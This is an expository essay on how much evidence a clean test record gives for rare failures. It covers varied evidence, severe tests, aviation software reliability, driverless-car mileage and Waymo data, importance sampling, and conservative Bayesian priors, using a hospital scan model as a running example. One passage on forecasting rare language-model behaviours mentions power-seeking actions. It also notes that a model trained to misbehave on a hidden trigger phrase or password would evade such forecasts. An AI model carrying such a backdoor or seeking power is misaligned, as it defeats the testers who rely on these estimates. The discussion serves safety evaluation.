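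Schupbach argues that independence can't be what makes evidence varied in general, because some of the best examples of varied evidence in science aren't independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He wondered whether their unusual size and shape caused the motion, so he tried the pollen of other plants, which jiggled too. Both experiments used the same water, lighting and method of suspending the grains, so if one was misleading, the other probably was as well. The second was still what he needed, because it ruled out the size and shape of the *Clarkia* grains as the explanation.

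### Differences that remove a rival

On Schupbach's account, a new test adds useful variety when it can distinguish the hypothesis from a rival that earlier tests had not ruled out. The hypothesis should lead us to expect the same result again, and the rival a different one. Brown went on to try powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved as well, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin concluded that the only remaining source of the motion was movement within the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory of 1905 implied.

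Schupbach also works out how much the removal of a rival is worth. Let H be the hypothesis, R the rival, C everything else that might be true, E the earlier results and N the new success. If H makes N almost certain, R makes it almost impossible, and H and R cannot both be true, then

P(H given E and N) ÷ P(H given E) ≈ [P(H)P(E|H) + P(R)P(E|R) + P(C)P(E|C)] ÷ [P(H)P(E|H) + P(C)P(E and N|C)].

The rival's term, P(R)P(E|R), appears only in the top line. Its size depends on how plausible the rival was at the start and how well it fitted the earlier results. In the table above, the rival that the model works only at the first hospital fitted the nine successes perfectly. If such a model were certain to fail elsewhere, one success at another hospital would have doubled the claim's probability to almost 100%. But it would succeed half the time elsewhere, so it takes several successes to rule out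 this rival.

Sometimes the hypothesis and its rival could both be true. The scan model might be able to recognise tumours and also rely on arrows that doctors had drawn on the images. If the arrows are enough to explain its successes, those successes are little evidence that it recognises tumours. Schupbach shows that ruling out this kind of rival restores the evidence's support for the hypothesis. If the developers erase the arrows and the model still finds the tumours, its earlier successes become stronger evidence that it recognises them.

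His account also changes how the hospital should view repeated scans of one patient. Ten scans from the same machine add little, but two from different machines are a good test of whether the model depends on the machine, partly because everything else stays the same.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, reached a similar view without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argued that a success is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have gone worse if the claim were false.

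If its trials are independent, the scan model's record is a severe test of the claim that it misses no more than one finding in 1,000 scans at the five hospitals, because a worse model would very probably have failed somewhere. The same record is a very weak test of the claim that the model works at every hospital, because a model that worked only at those five would have been just as likely to produce it. In the example with two rivals, a model that works only at the first hospital would pass one trial elsewhere half the time but would pass five only 3% of the time, so five successes elsewhere are a severe test against that rival.

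Mayo and the Bayesians disagree about claims that were initially improbable. Suppose only one model in 1,000 works everywhere and the rest work only where their developers tested them. Even after five successes elsewhere, the probability that this model works everywhere is about 3%. Howson argued from cases like this that a claim can pass a severe test and still be almost certainly false. Mayo replied that the share of good models in a population does not measure how well the tests support a claim about this one. A hospital deciding whether to install the model has reason to care about the 3% if it has real evidence that good models are that rare. Without such evidence, severity is still useful, because people who disagree about the starting probabilities can agree on how often a bad model would have passed.

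### When the same instrument is better

Bovens and Hartmann found that less varied evidence can sometimes confirm a hypothesis more. They compare two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two instruments. Their result depends on what an unreliable instrument does, so the details matter:

1. A hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. It has a testable consequence that holds with probability 90% if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false.
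2. An instrument reports whether the consequence holds. There is a 20% chance that the instrument is reliable, in which case its reports are always correct.
3. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report 20% of the time whether or not the consequence holds.
4. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 65%, and the probability that the instrument is reliable to 38%.
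5. If the same instrument gives a second positive report, the hypothesis rises to 80%.
6. If a separate instrument gives the second report, the hypothesis rises only to 77%.

The repeated report does better because it is also evidence about the instrument. A randomiser would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so the single instrument's probability of being reliable rises to 76%. With two instruments, each reaches only 46%. In general, with r for the probability that an instrument is reliable and a for the chance that a randomiser gives a positive report, the single instrument is better when

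(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2.

This requires both a and r to be below a half. In other words, we must distrust the instrument at the start, and it must be one that would usually give negative reports if it were unreliable. The people or programs that score a model's trials are instruments in this sense, with "success" as the positive report. Careless scorers tend to let mistakes through, which makes a high. By Bovens and Hartmann's formula, a success report from a second scorer then confirms more than another from the first, however much or little we trusted the first.

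Claveau thinks that randomisers are rare in science. An economist who computes a correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer both times, whether or not the correlation is evidence about the cause of unemployment. If the OPERA team had repeated its experiment with the same equipment, physicists would have been unimpressed, because a hidden fault would have produced the same error again.

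He therefore replaced the randomiser with a biased source, which always gives a positive report or always gives a negative one, regardless of the truth. With the numbers above, the first positive report still raises the probability of the hypothesis to 65%. A second report from the same source leaves it at 65%, while a second positive report from a separate source raises it to 77%. Under this assumption, two fully independent sources always confirm more than one source used twice.

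Claveau found exceptions again when he allowed sources to be partly independent. In some cases, making two sources slightly more independent lowered the probability of the hypothesis, though only if each had less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. A later critic found inconsistencies in his measure of partial independence, and the exceptions disappeared under the critic's proposed measure. For example, suppose each source has a 10% chance of being reliable and an unreliable one has a 1% chance of being biased towards positive reports. Claveau's rule then gives one combination of biases an impossible probability of −0.5% when the sources are halfway between full dependence and full independence.

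Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, point out that both models treat an unreliable instrument as giving no information. They examine instruments that make random errors or have a bias that does not determine every report. A tired doctor who overlooks some but not all of the model's misses is more like these instruments.

### Reports that are too good

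In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier distinguish between evidence from independent sources and evidence about different consequences of a hypothesis. They find that testing different consequences can fail to provide stronger confirmation even when the source is probably reliable.

Suppose a source has a 90% chance of being reliable and a 10% chance of reporting positively on everything. It reports on consequences of a hypothesis, each of which holds 30% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 66%. A second positive report, on a different consequence, lowers it to 62%. Both consequences would hold only 9% of the time even if the hypothesis were true, so the second report raises the probability that the source reports positively on everything from 36% to 69%.

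Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". This exception is easy to avoid in judging a model's record. With a single source, it can occur only if the two probabilities, here 30% and 10%, add up to less than 100%. A model that works at every hospital should almost certainly pass a fair trial at a new one, so the first probability is close to 100%. The exception is a danger when someone reports success on trials that even a good model would usually fail. The hospital should then check the person or program that scored the trials before it trusts the model.

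### Which differences count

Any two trials differ in countless ways, which might include the day the scan was taken or whether the patient's record number is odd or even. A developer could collect scans from every day of the week and call the record varied. This resembles the generality problem, in which the same judgement belongs to many types and someone has to choose between them.

On Schupbach's account, a difference between tests matters if some plausible explanation of the model's past successes implies that it would change the result. There is no reason to think that a model reads scans better on Tuesdays, so also testing it on Fridays rules out no such explanation. But if the hospital uses its older machine on Fridays, a Friday test could rule out the explanation that the model succeeds only on scans from the newer one.

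What counts as plausible depends on what people know at the time. Brown tested whether the sexual drive of pollen caused its motion, a possibility that no physicist would bother to test now. It also depends on who is judging. If the hospital in the table had begun by thinking the model 100 times as likely to work everywhere as to work only at the first hospital, then after nine successes it would put the probability that the model works everywhere at about 99.0%. A first success elsewhere would raise that to 99.5%, a gain of half a point instead of 16. A supplier and a hospital can therefore disagree about whether a sixth site is worth the money, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. The hospital has a good reason not to start at 100 to 1, because the pneumonia networks could recognise which hospital an image came from.

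The answer is weaker against explanations that nobody has thought of. Schupbach's formula puts them all into C, and a new success reduces C only if some of them predict a failure. Few people would have guessed beforehand that a Covid-19 model might be using the space above patients' shoulders. Choosing some settings at random helps, because a random hospital will differ from the old ones in ways that nobody listed. Changing many things at once also helps, because a success at a hospital with different machines, technicians and patients counts against several rivals, including some that nobody has thought of. If the model fails there, the developers will not know which difference was responsible, but they can then vary one thing at a time to find out, as Brown did.

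### Naming the rival first

This suggests a way to judge any track record. Someone should write down the best explanation of the past successes on which the model would still be unsafe to use, then ask which trial that explanation predicts the model would fail. For the scan model, the list might begin like this:

| Rival explanation of the clean record | Trial that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The model relies on arrows that doctors drew on the images | The same scans without the arrows |
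| It recognises patients whose scans were in its training data | New patients at the same five hospitals |
| It works only on images from these hospitals' machines | The same patients scanned on a different machine |
| The doctors who checked its readings overlook the same findings | Comparison with the patients' diagnoses a year later |
| All the dangerous findings were large and obvious | Scans with small, early tumours |

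Testing the model at a sixth hospital might expose the first three, but it would probably miss the fourth if the same doctors checked the results. It would also miss the fifth if the new patients' tumours were large too.

To decide which test to run first, the hospital can multiply the probability of each rival explanation by the chance that the test would expose it if it were true, then weigh the result against the time and effort required. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that the model relies on arrows in the scans, and rerunning the scans without them would almost certainly show this. That test has about a 5% chance of finding a fatal flaw and might take an afternoon. Suppose it also thinks there is a 20% chance that the model works only on these machines, and scanning ten patients on a different one would reveal the problem 90% of the time. That test has an 18% chance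 of finding a flaw but may take months to arrange. The hospital should erase the arrows first and begin arranging the other test the same day.

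## When no feasible record is long enough

The hospital would need about 30,000 independent clean scans to show that its model misses no more than one finding in 10,000. Collecting them would be expensive but possible. A national programme that read 40 million scans a year and could accept only four misses would need a miss rate of at most one in ten million. Showing that would take about 30 million clean scans, which nobody will collect before switching the model on. Engineers who certify aircraft software face far stricter targets, and in the early 1990s some of them worked out why testing cannot show that software meets them.

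### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities ask that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, call such requirements ultra-high, and also cite a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in a trillion hours. The size of airline fleets helps justify the aviation figure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years, so even at that rate it has about a 10% chance of one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

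Suppose a tester runs a flight-control program for t₀ hours and sees no failure. By the rule of three, she would need three billion such hours to show the required rate. Littlewood and Strigini ask a slightly different question, which is how long the program will probably keep working. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they get

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

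When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, a program must already have run for a billion, or about 114,000 years.

In the simplest case, someone who does have a prior opinion can replace t₀ with b + t₀, where b is the number of failure-free hours she counts that opinion as equivalent to. If she can run only 1,000 hours of tests and wants an even chance of another million hours without failure, b has to be 999,000. She must therefore believe nearly all of the conclusion before testing, because the test contributes only a thousandth of the total.

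Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and the first failure among 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

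When a program fails, engineers usually repair the fault and carry on. They then use a reliability growth model, a curve fitted to the times between failures, to predict how reliable the repaired program is. This helps at modest levels of reliability. But the faults that cause failures most often are found first, so each repair improves the program less than the one before and the next fault takes longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

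Butler and Finelli fitted such curves to six experimental programs and estimated when each program would be reliable enough for a flight-control system that takes ten inputs a second. One program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the growth models mostly assume that it doesn't. Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

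Systems that receive few inputs are an exception, because a computer can run through years of inputs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.32 years of testing would be enough for the aviation target. A computer could likewise feed the scan model several years of a hospital's scans in a few days, but a doctor would still have to judge whether each answer was right.

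Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed the debate twenty years on in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought the problem was much the same. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt was now about the simulator and the program that marks the answers. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the marking program overlooks some kind of failure, a billion clean tests will not reduce that chance.

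Regulators have dealt with this in two ways. The guidelines for airliner software prescribed good development practice instead of a numerical estimate of reliability, on the grounds that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini object that this approach demands a very low failure rate but certifies the software by a method that cannot demonstrate it. British nuclear guidance barred engineers from assuming that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which is also the hospital's limit, and required separate safety mechanisms to supply the rest of the protection.

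Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They replied in 2011 that they had set no such limit, because it depends on the system, the evidence that people can collect and how much they can spend. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) agrees that quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case, but shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case. He warns that engineers who merely follow a standard where quantification is possible may miss chances to reduce the risk.

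### How far a car would have to drive

Driverless cars bring the same arithmetic to a failure that most people can picture. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do as well. If every mile is an independent trial, the number of miles without a death is

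n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves in six years. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for injuries and crashes, which are much more common, and for two harder tasks:

| Miles needed at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
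|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 80% power in the last row is the chance that the test will detect the improvement if it exists. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better cars about 99. That difference of 25 is larger than the 10 or so by which a count of 99 typically varies by chance, so the test would usually detect the improvement. Over a tenth of that distance, the expected counts are 12 and 10, which are too close to tell apart. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet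 of 100 cars.

Large improvements are easier to show. A car that causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If the test instead allowed up to two deaths in 578 million miles, which gives the same 95% confidence, the car would pass 87% of the time. These distances were impractical for 100 test cars, but a company with thousands of taxis can cover them in a few years. Those taxis must already be on the road, so RAND's conclusion that nobody can demonstrate safety by driving before release still stands.

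Kalra and Paddock regard their figures as optimistic. They treat the human death rate as known, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and may keep falling. They also note that a regulator would need fewer miles if it expected the cars to be better than human drivers but required only that they be at most slightly worse.

The blog Driverless Future published several objections to the RAND report. One is that the report counts deaths, although one crash can kill several people and the number killed depends on much besides the driver. This is correct, but counting fatal crashes instead lowers the human rate to about 1.03 per 100 million miles and raises the required distance to 291 million miles. Another is that a single mileage figure hides where the cars drove. Interstate highways carry about a quarter of American traffic but have only about 12% of fatal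 crashes, so a developer could build up easy miles there. That is a good reason to weight test miles by the intended use, but weighting doesn't shorten the test either.

Its objection to assuming a constant failure rate is more serious. When one driverless car crashes, its developer can correct the fault in every car, or ground them all the same day, so the failure rate should tend to fall as failures occur. A fleet is therefore less dangerous to try out than a drug with an unknown side effect. But an update can also introduce a new fault into every car at once, so Littlewood and Strigini would not accept a good record before a repair as a substitute for one after it. The blog also argues that keeping safe cars off the road leads to more deaths. This affects how much evidence a regulator should demand, but not how much evidence a given number of miles provides.

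### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five urban areas, using police records and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It publishes percentages and differences, from which one can work out the counts:

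| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, and at the human rate they would have been expected to have 58. Given a count of three, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.75. So, with 95% confidence, Waymo's true rate of serious crashes is at least about 87% below the human rate, if the estimate of the human rate is right.

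The human injury rate is the less reliable figure in the comparison. Many people never report minor injuries to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The comparison covers only surface streets, in cities where it hardly ever snows. It also pools every version of the software, although recent versions account for most of the miles. Waymo does these calculations itself, but it uses crash reports it must file with the federal road safety agency, and it publishes the data for others to check.

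Waymo has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, with reductions ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that range comes from differences in the human crash rate, which is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate varies only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. A claim such as "90% safer" therefore depends heavily on the local human crash rate.

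The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, published its own study in July 2026. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, it found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. They rear-ended other cars 91% less often, and other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often. The study covered more types of crash than Waymo's own comparison, and both found large reductions overall. This agreement is useful because a second team made its own choices about what to count.

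Neither study shows whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its table includes three crashes with serious injury or death (judging by the city rates, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco), so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal, though it leaves out crashes for which it has not yet obtained the police report. At the national rate of about 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had 2.8 over the same distance. Even if Waymo had none, drivers with the human rate would have a 6% chance of doing as well. If it had three, its rate would be about the same as the human one.

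The national rate is probably too low a benchmark here. Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, so the human figure should count a two-car crash twice. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and if the same is true of fatal crashes, human drivers would have about five vehicles in fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A count of zero would then be good evidence that Waymo does better, but a count of three or fewer would happen about a quarter of the time even if Waymo were no safer than human drivers. So the direct evidence on deaths remains thin, even though the record is almost as long as the 275 million miles that RAND required.

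### Letting injuries stand in for deaths

Driverless Future's main objection to RAND is that nobody has to wait for deaths. A car that is much better than people at avoiding injuries will probably be better at avoiding deaths too, and a tester can measure injuries with about a seventieth of the miles. Injury crashes would then be a surrogate event, a more frequent event that testers count in place of the rare failure that matters. The reasoning rests on a simple identity:

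rate of fatal crashes = rate of injury crashes × share of injury crashes that kill someone.

Testers can measure the first factor on the right, but they have to make an assumption about the second, usually that it is about the same for the new system as for the old one.

Waymo's figures show how far that assumption would have to be wrong for its cars to kill as many people as human drivers do. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, so those crashes would have to be 5.6 times as deadly. The margin is even larger for serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 of these, and on the national figures roughly one in 20, or about 2.8, would have been fatal. To match that, more than one in three of Waymo's serious crashes would have to be fatal, even at its upper bound of 7.75.

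About 5.7% of the human injury crashes were serious, compared with 1.6% of Waymo's, so comparing injury crashes alone understated Waymo's advantage in serious ones. This makes sense given the types of crash Waymo still has. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of its injury crashes, but only a sixth of the human ones. Waymo had only two single-vehicle crashes, where one would expect 72.

A car could cause few injuries but many deaths, though Driverless Future finds this hard to imagine. Suppose a car handles everyday traffic perfectly but, once in 50 million miles, fails to recognise a lorry lying across the road and drives into it at full speed. It would have hardly any minor crashes and about twice the human rate of fatal ones. Three serious crashes are too few to exclude a fault like that. On present evidence, Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers on the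 streets where they drive, but that conclusion assumes they have no rare, deadly fault. We can infer little from it about motorways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

Surrogate events can also mislead because developers work to reduce whatever the testers count. Fractures are common and tumours rare, so the scan model's developers might judge each version by how many rib fractures it missed, and train it until it missed almost none. The hospital could then learn little about missed tumours from the rate of missed fractures. It would do better to choose a surrogate that the developers did not train against, and to check on an earlier version that surrogate misses and missed tumours rose and fell together.

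### Testing the hard cases more often

Testers can also look for failures where they expect to find them. In importance sampling, they draw test cases from a distribution that contains many more hard cases than the intended use does, and then correct for having done so. If P(x) is the chance of meeting case x in use, Q(x) its chance of appearing in the test, and f(x) is 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n cases is

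failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

A failure on a case that the test made 100 times more common than it should be counts for a hundredth of a failure.

Suppose that 1% of scans are hard, perhaps because a rib partly hides a tumour, and that the model misses the finding on 0.5% of the hard scans and on no others. Its overall failure rate is one in 20,000. A tester who draws scans at random needs about 200,000 to see ten misses, while one who draws only hard scans needs about 2,000. She can then multiply the 0.5% failure rate on hard scans by the 1% of scans that are hard to get the overall rate.

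Now suppose that the model also misses 50 findings among the other 990,000 scans, which doubles the true rate. If the tester adds 100 ordinary scans to her 2,000 hard ones, there is a 99.5% chance that she will see no miss among them, and she will report half the true rate with a misleadingly small margin of error. If she does see one, it is weighted so heavily that her estimate jumps to about 1%. Even with no misses, 100 ordinary scans only give an upper bound of about 3%, far above any rate she wanted to show. Importance sampling saves a great deal of work only if the tester already knows where nearly all the failures are.

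Some methods put a guaranteed bound on such estimates, but most methods for rare events report only an estimate or an approximate interval. Ray and Thakkar explain that one kind of bound is available if the weights P/Q have a maximum, which they do when the test gives every possible case at least some minimum chance of appearing.

To test hard cases, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in the place of one of the cars. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A few dozen crashes of this kind are more informative than millions of uneventful miles. But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out any that only a computer would cause. A simulator that makes the other cars too predictable would also inflate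 the results.

### Proving part of the range correct

Testers can leave out cases on which they know that the model cannot fail. Ray and Thakkar give the arithmetic for software that must fail less than once in a billion runs. Testing alone takes about three billion clean runs. If someone first proves the program correct on everything except a fraction w of the inputs, and the tester then samples only from that remainder, the upper bound becomes 3w/n:

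| Share of inputs without a proof | Clean runs needed for one failure in a billion |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |

The hospital already does something like this when it tests only on the 2% of scans that show something dangerous, since no other scan can produce a missed finding. It then needs about 600 scans without a miss instead of 30,000. If dangerous findings are twice as common as it thinks, the bound it reports on the miss rate across all scans will be half what it should be.

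Results for programs also depend on the mix of inputs. Ray and Thakkar tried their method on a public collection of 601 test programs for software verification. They excluded 475, mostly because those programs ran too long or contained features that their tool did not handle, and got an exact failure rate for 59 of the remaining 126. The collection does not state how often each input occurs in practice, so they assumed a distribution in which small numbers are common and none exceeds 99. Their certificates hold for that distribution, so a company that used one would have to know the distribution of its own inputs.

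Proofs can also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They also noted that we learn nothing about how often a program fails by finding an error in its proof. In 2011 they complained that although the tools had improved, nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

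They suggest a cautious way to allow for such doubts, which is to treat the system as certain to fail if the assumption is wrong. Then

chance of failure ≤ chance of failure if the assumption holds + chance that it does not.

An engineer who is 99.9% sure of a proof cannot show a failure probability below one in 1,000 this way, whatever the first term is. This is pessimistic, because a program with a flawed proof may still work well. But the same limit applies to a surrogate event or a simulator, and it means a claim of one in a billion needs an assumption that is almost beyond doubt.

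### Extrapolating from near misses

A record with no failures doesn't show which successes were narrow escapes. If testers can measure how close each trial came to failing, they can use the narrowest escapes to estimate how often failures will occur. Hydrologists similarly estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river levels.

Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A language model chooses its words partly at random, so any query has some chance, usually tiny, of producing a harmful answer. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it without ever seeing the harmful answer, for example by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular dangerous text. The method then goes as follows:

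1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
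4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one query in a million, and convert the score back to a probability.

On a straight line, each tenfold step towards rarer queries divides −ln p by the same number. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, and the forecast repeats that factor:

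| Queries at least this risky | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Asking the 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly produce no harmful answer. But the forecast is that a million users' queries would probably include one with a 1-in-15 chance of producing a harmful answer.

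Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts against the results on sets of queries up to three orders of magnitude larger than the samples they had fitted. The behaviours they forecast included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. Most forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured risk, and they were more accurate than those from a simpler bell-shaped curve fitted to the logarithms.

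Accuracy within a factor of ten is impressive for this kind of problem, but errors grow as the forecast extends further beyond the data. If the second measurement in the example had been 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for one query in a million would have been 1 in 72 instead of 1 in 15. A threefold error at the edge of the data becomes an almost fivefold error three steps later. The method also relies on only a handful of the highest scores.

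The method also assumes that the worst queries are extreme versions of the ones in the sample. If someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a query contains a particular phrase, queries without the phrase will have ordinary scores, and the line through those scores will not predict how the model responds to queries with it. The assumption also fails when people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers, because their queries do not come from the distribution the testers sampled.

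Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared extrapolation with importance sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They studied how often each of several very small language models would choose a particular word fragment as the most likely continuation of a random input. The true rates were between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Because the models were so small, Wu and Hilton could measure these rates directly by running more than four billion inputs, then check how close each method came with about 65,000.

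Importance sampling searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely, then reweighted the results to correct for this. Extrapolation fitted a probability distribution to the numbers the model computes just before choosing its output, and calculated how often that distribution would favour the rare one, without searching for inputs that made it more likely. Both did better than plain random sampling, which usually finds no examples at these rates, and importance sampling did best.

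Wu and Hilton still thought the field needed new methods, because importance sampling has to find inputs on which the model fails. For a large model, the dangerous input may be one that no tester can construct, such as a message containing a password. A method that works from the model's internal numbers could in principle give a warning without finding that input. Neither their estimates nor those of Jones and colleagues have a guaranteed upper bound on risk, so they are more convincing when they show that a model is riskier than its clean record suggests than when they suggest it is safe.

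The hospital could try a simple version on its own record. Suppose the scan model gives each scan a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags those above 10, so a dangerous scan that scores 11 is a near miss. If the lowest scores among 600 dangerous scans are 38, 41 and 44, the hospital has more reason for confidence than if they are 11, 12 and 14, although the model missed none in either case. The hospital can check the extrapolation by fitting the curve to 60 of the scans and seeing whether it predicts the lowest scores among all 600, but this tests only the first tenfold step, from 60 scans to 600.

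## Counting what was known before the tests

The hospital also has evidence from outside the tests. It may know how an earlier version of the model performed, how the developers built and checked this one, and how often similar products lived up to their makers' claims. If the hospital counts this evidence, it needs a shorter record when the evidence is favourable and a longer one when it gives good reason for doubt.

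Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much prior confidence changes the testing that driverless cars need. In this section "confidence" means the probability that a person gives to a claim, not the confidence level of an upper bound. RAND's figure was 275 million miles without a death. Someone who was 90% confident before any road test that the cars were 100 times as safe as human drivers would need only 69 million such miles to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Someone who was 10% confident beforehand that they were 100 times as safe would need 476 million.

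Confidence formed before the tests can be badly misplaced. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly even though its developers had spent heavily on checking it.

### Stating only part of a prior

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody at the hospital could defend such a detailed prior, and the choice of prior affects the result, as the gap between Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors showed. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and others introduced in 2011, requires much less. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, the developers' target. Many priors are consistent with that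 statement, and the method uses the one that leaves her with the least confidence in the claim she wants to make.

Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most b, where b is higher than ε, and the model has passed n independent trials. A model with failure rate x does this with probability (1 − x)^n, which falls as x rises. The least favourable prior therefore has two parts:

- It puts the whole of θ at ε, because a clean record is less probable there than at any lower rate.
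- It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as probable as it can be. Any part of it placed between ε and b would help the claim.

Bayes' rule then gives

confidence that the rate is at most b = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

For the scan model, let n be 3,000, ε one in 10,000 and b one in 1,000, and treat the scans as independent for now. A model that meets the goal passes with probability 0.741, and one just above b passes with probability 0.050, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model meets the goal by about 15. An assessor who began 50% confident that it does ends at 94%, and one who began at 10% ends at 62%.

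The hospital's own limit is one in 10,000, and the calculation above cannot help with it. If the goal and the limit are the same, the least favourable prior puts the doubtful part just above the limit, where a clean record is practically as probable as it is at the goal. Confidence then stays at θ however long the record grows. The assessor needs an opinion about a stricter goal, such as one in 100,000:

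| Prior probability that the model meets the goal | Rate at most 1 in 1,000, after 3,000 clean scans (goal: 1 in 10,000) | Rate at most 1 in 10,000, after 3,000 clean scans (goal: 1 in 100,000) | Clean scans needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 13% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 94% | 57% | 33,000 |
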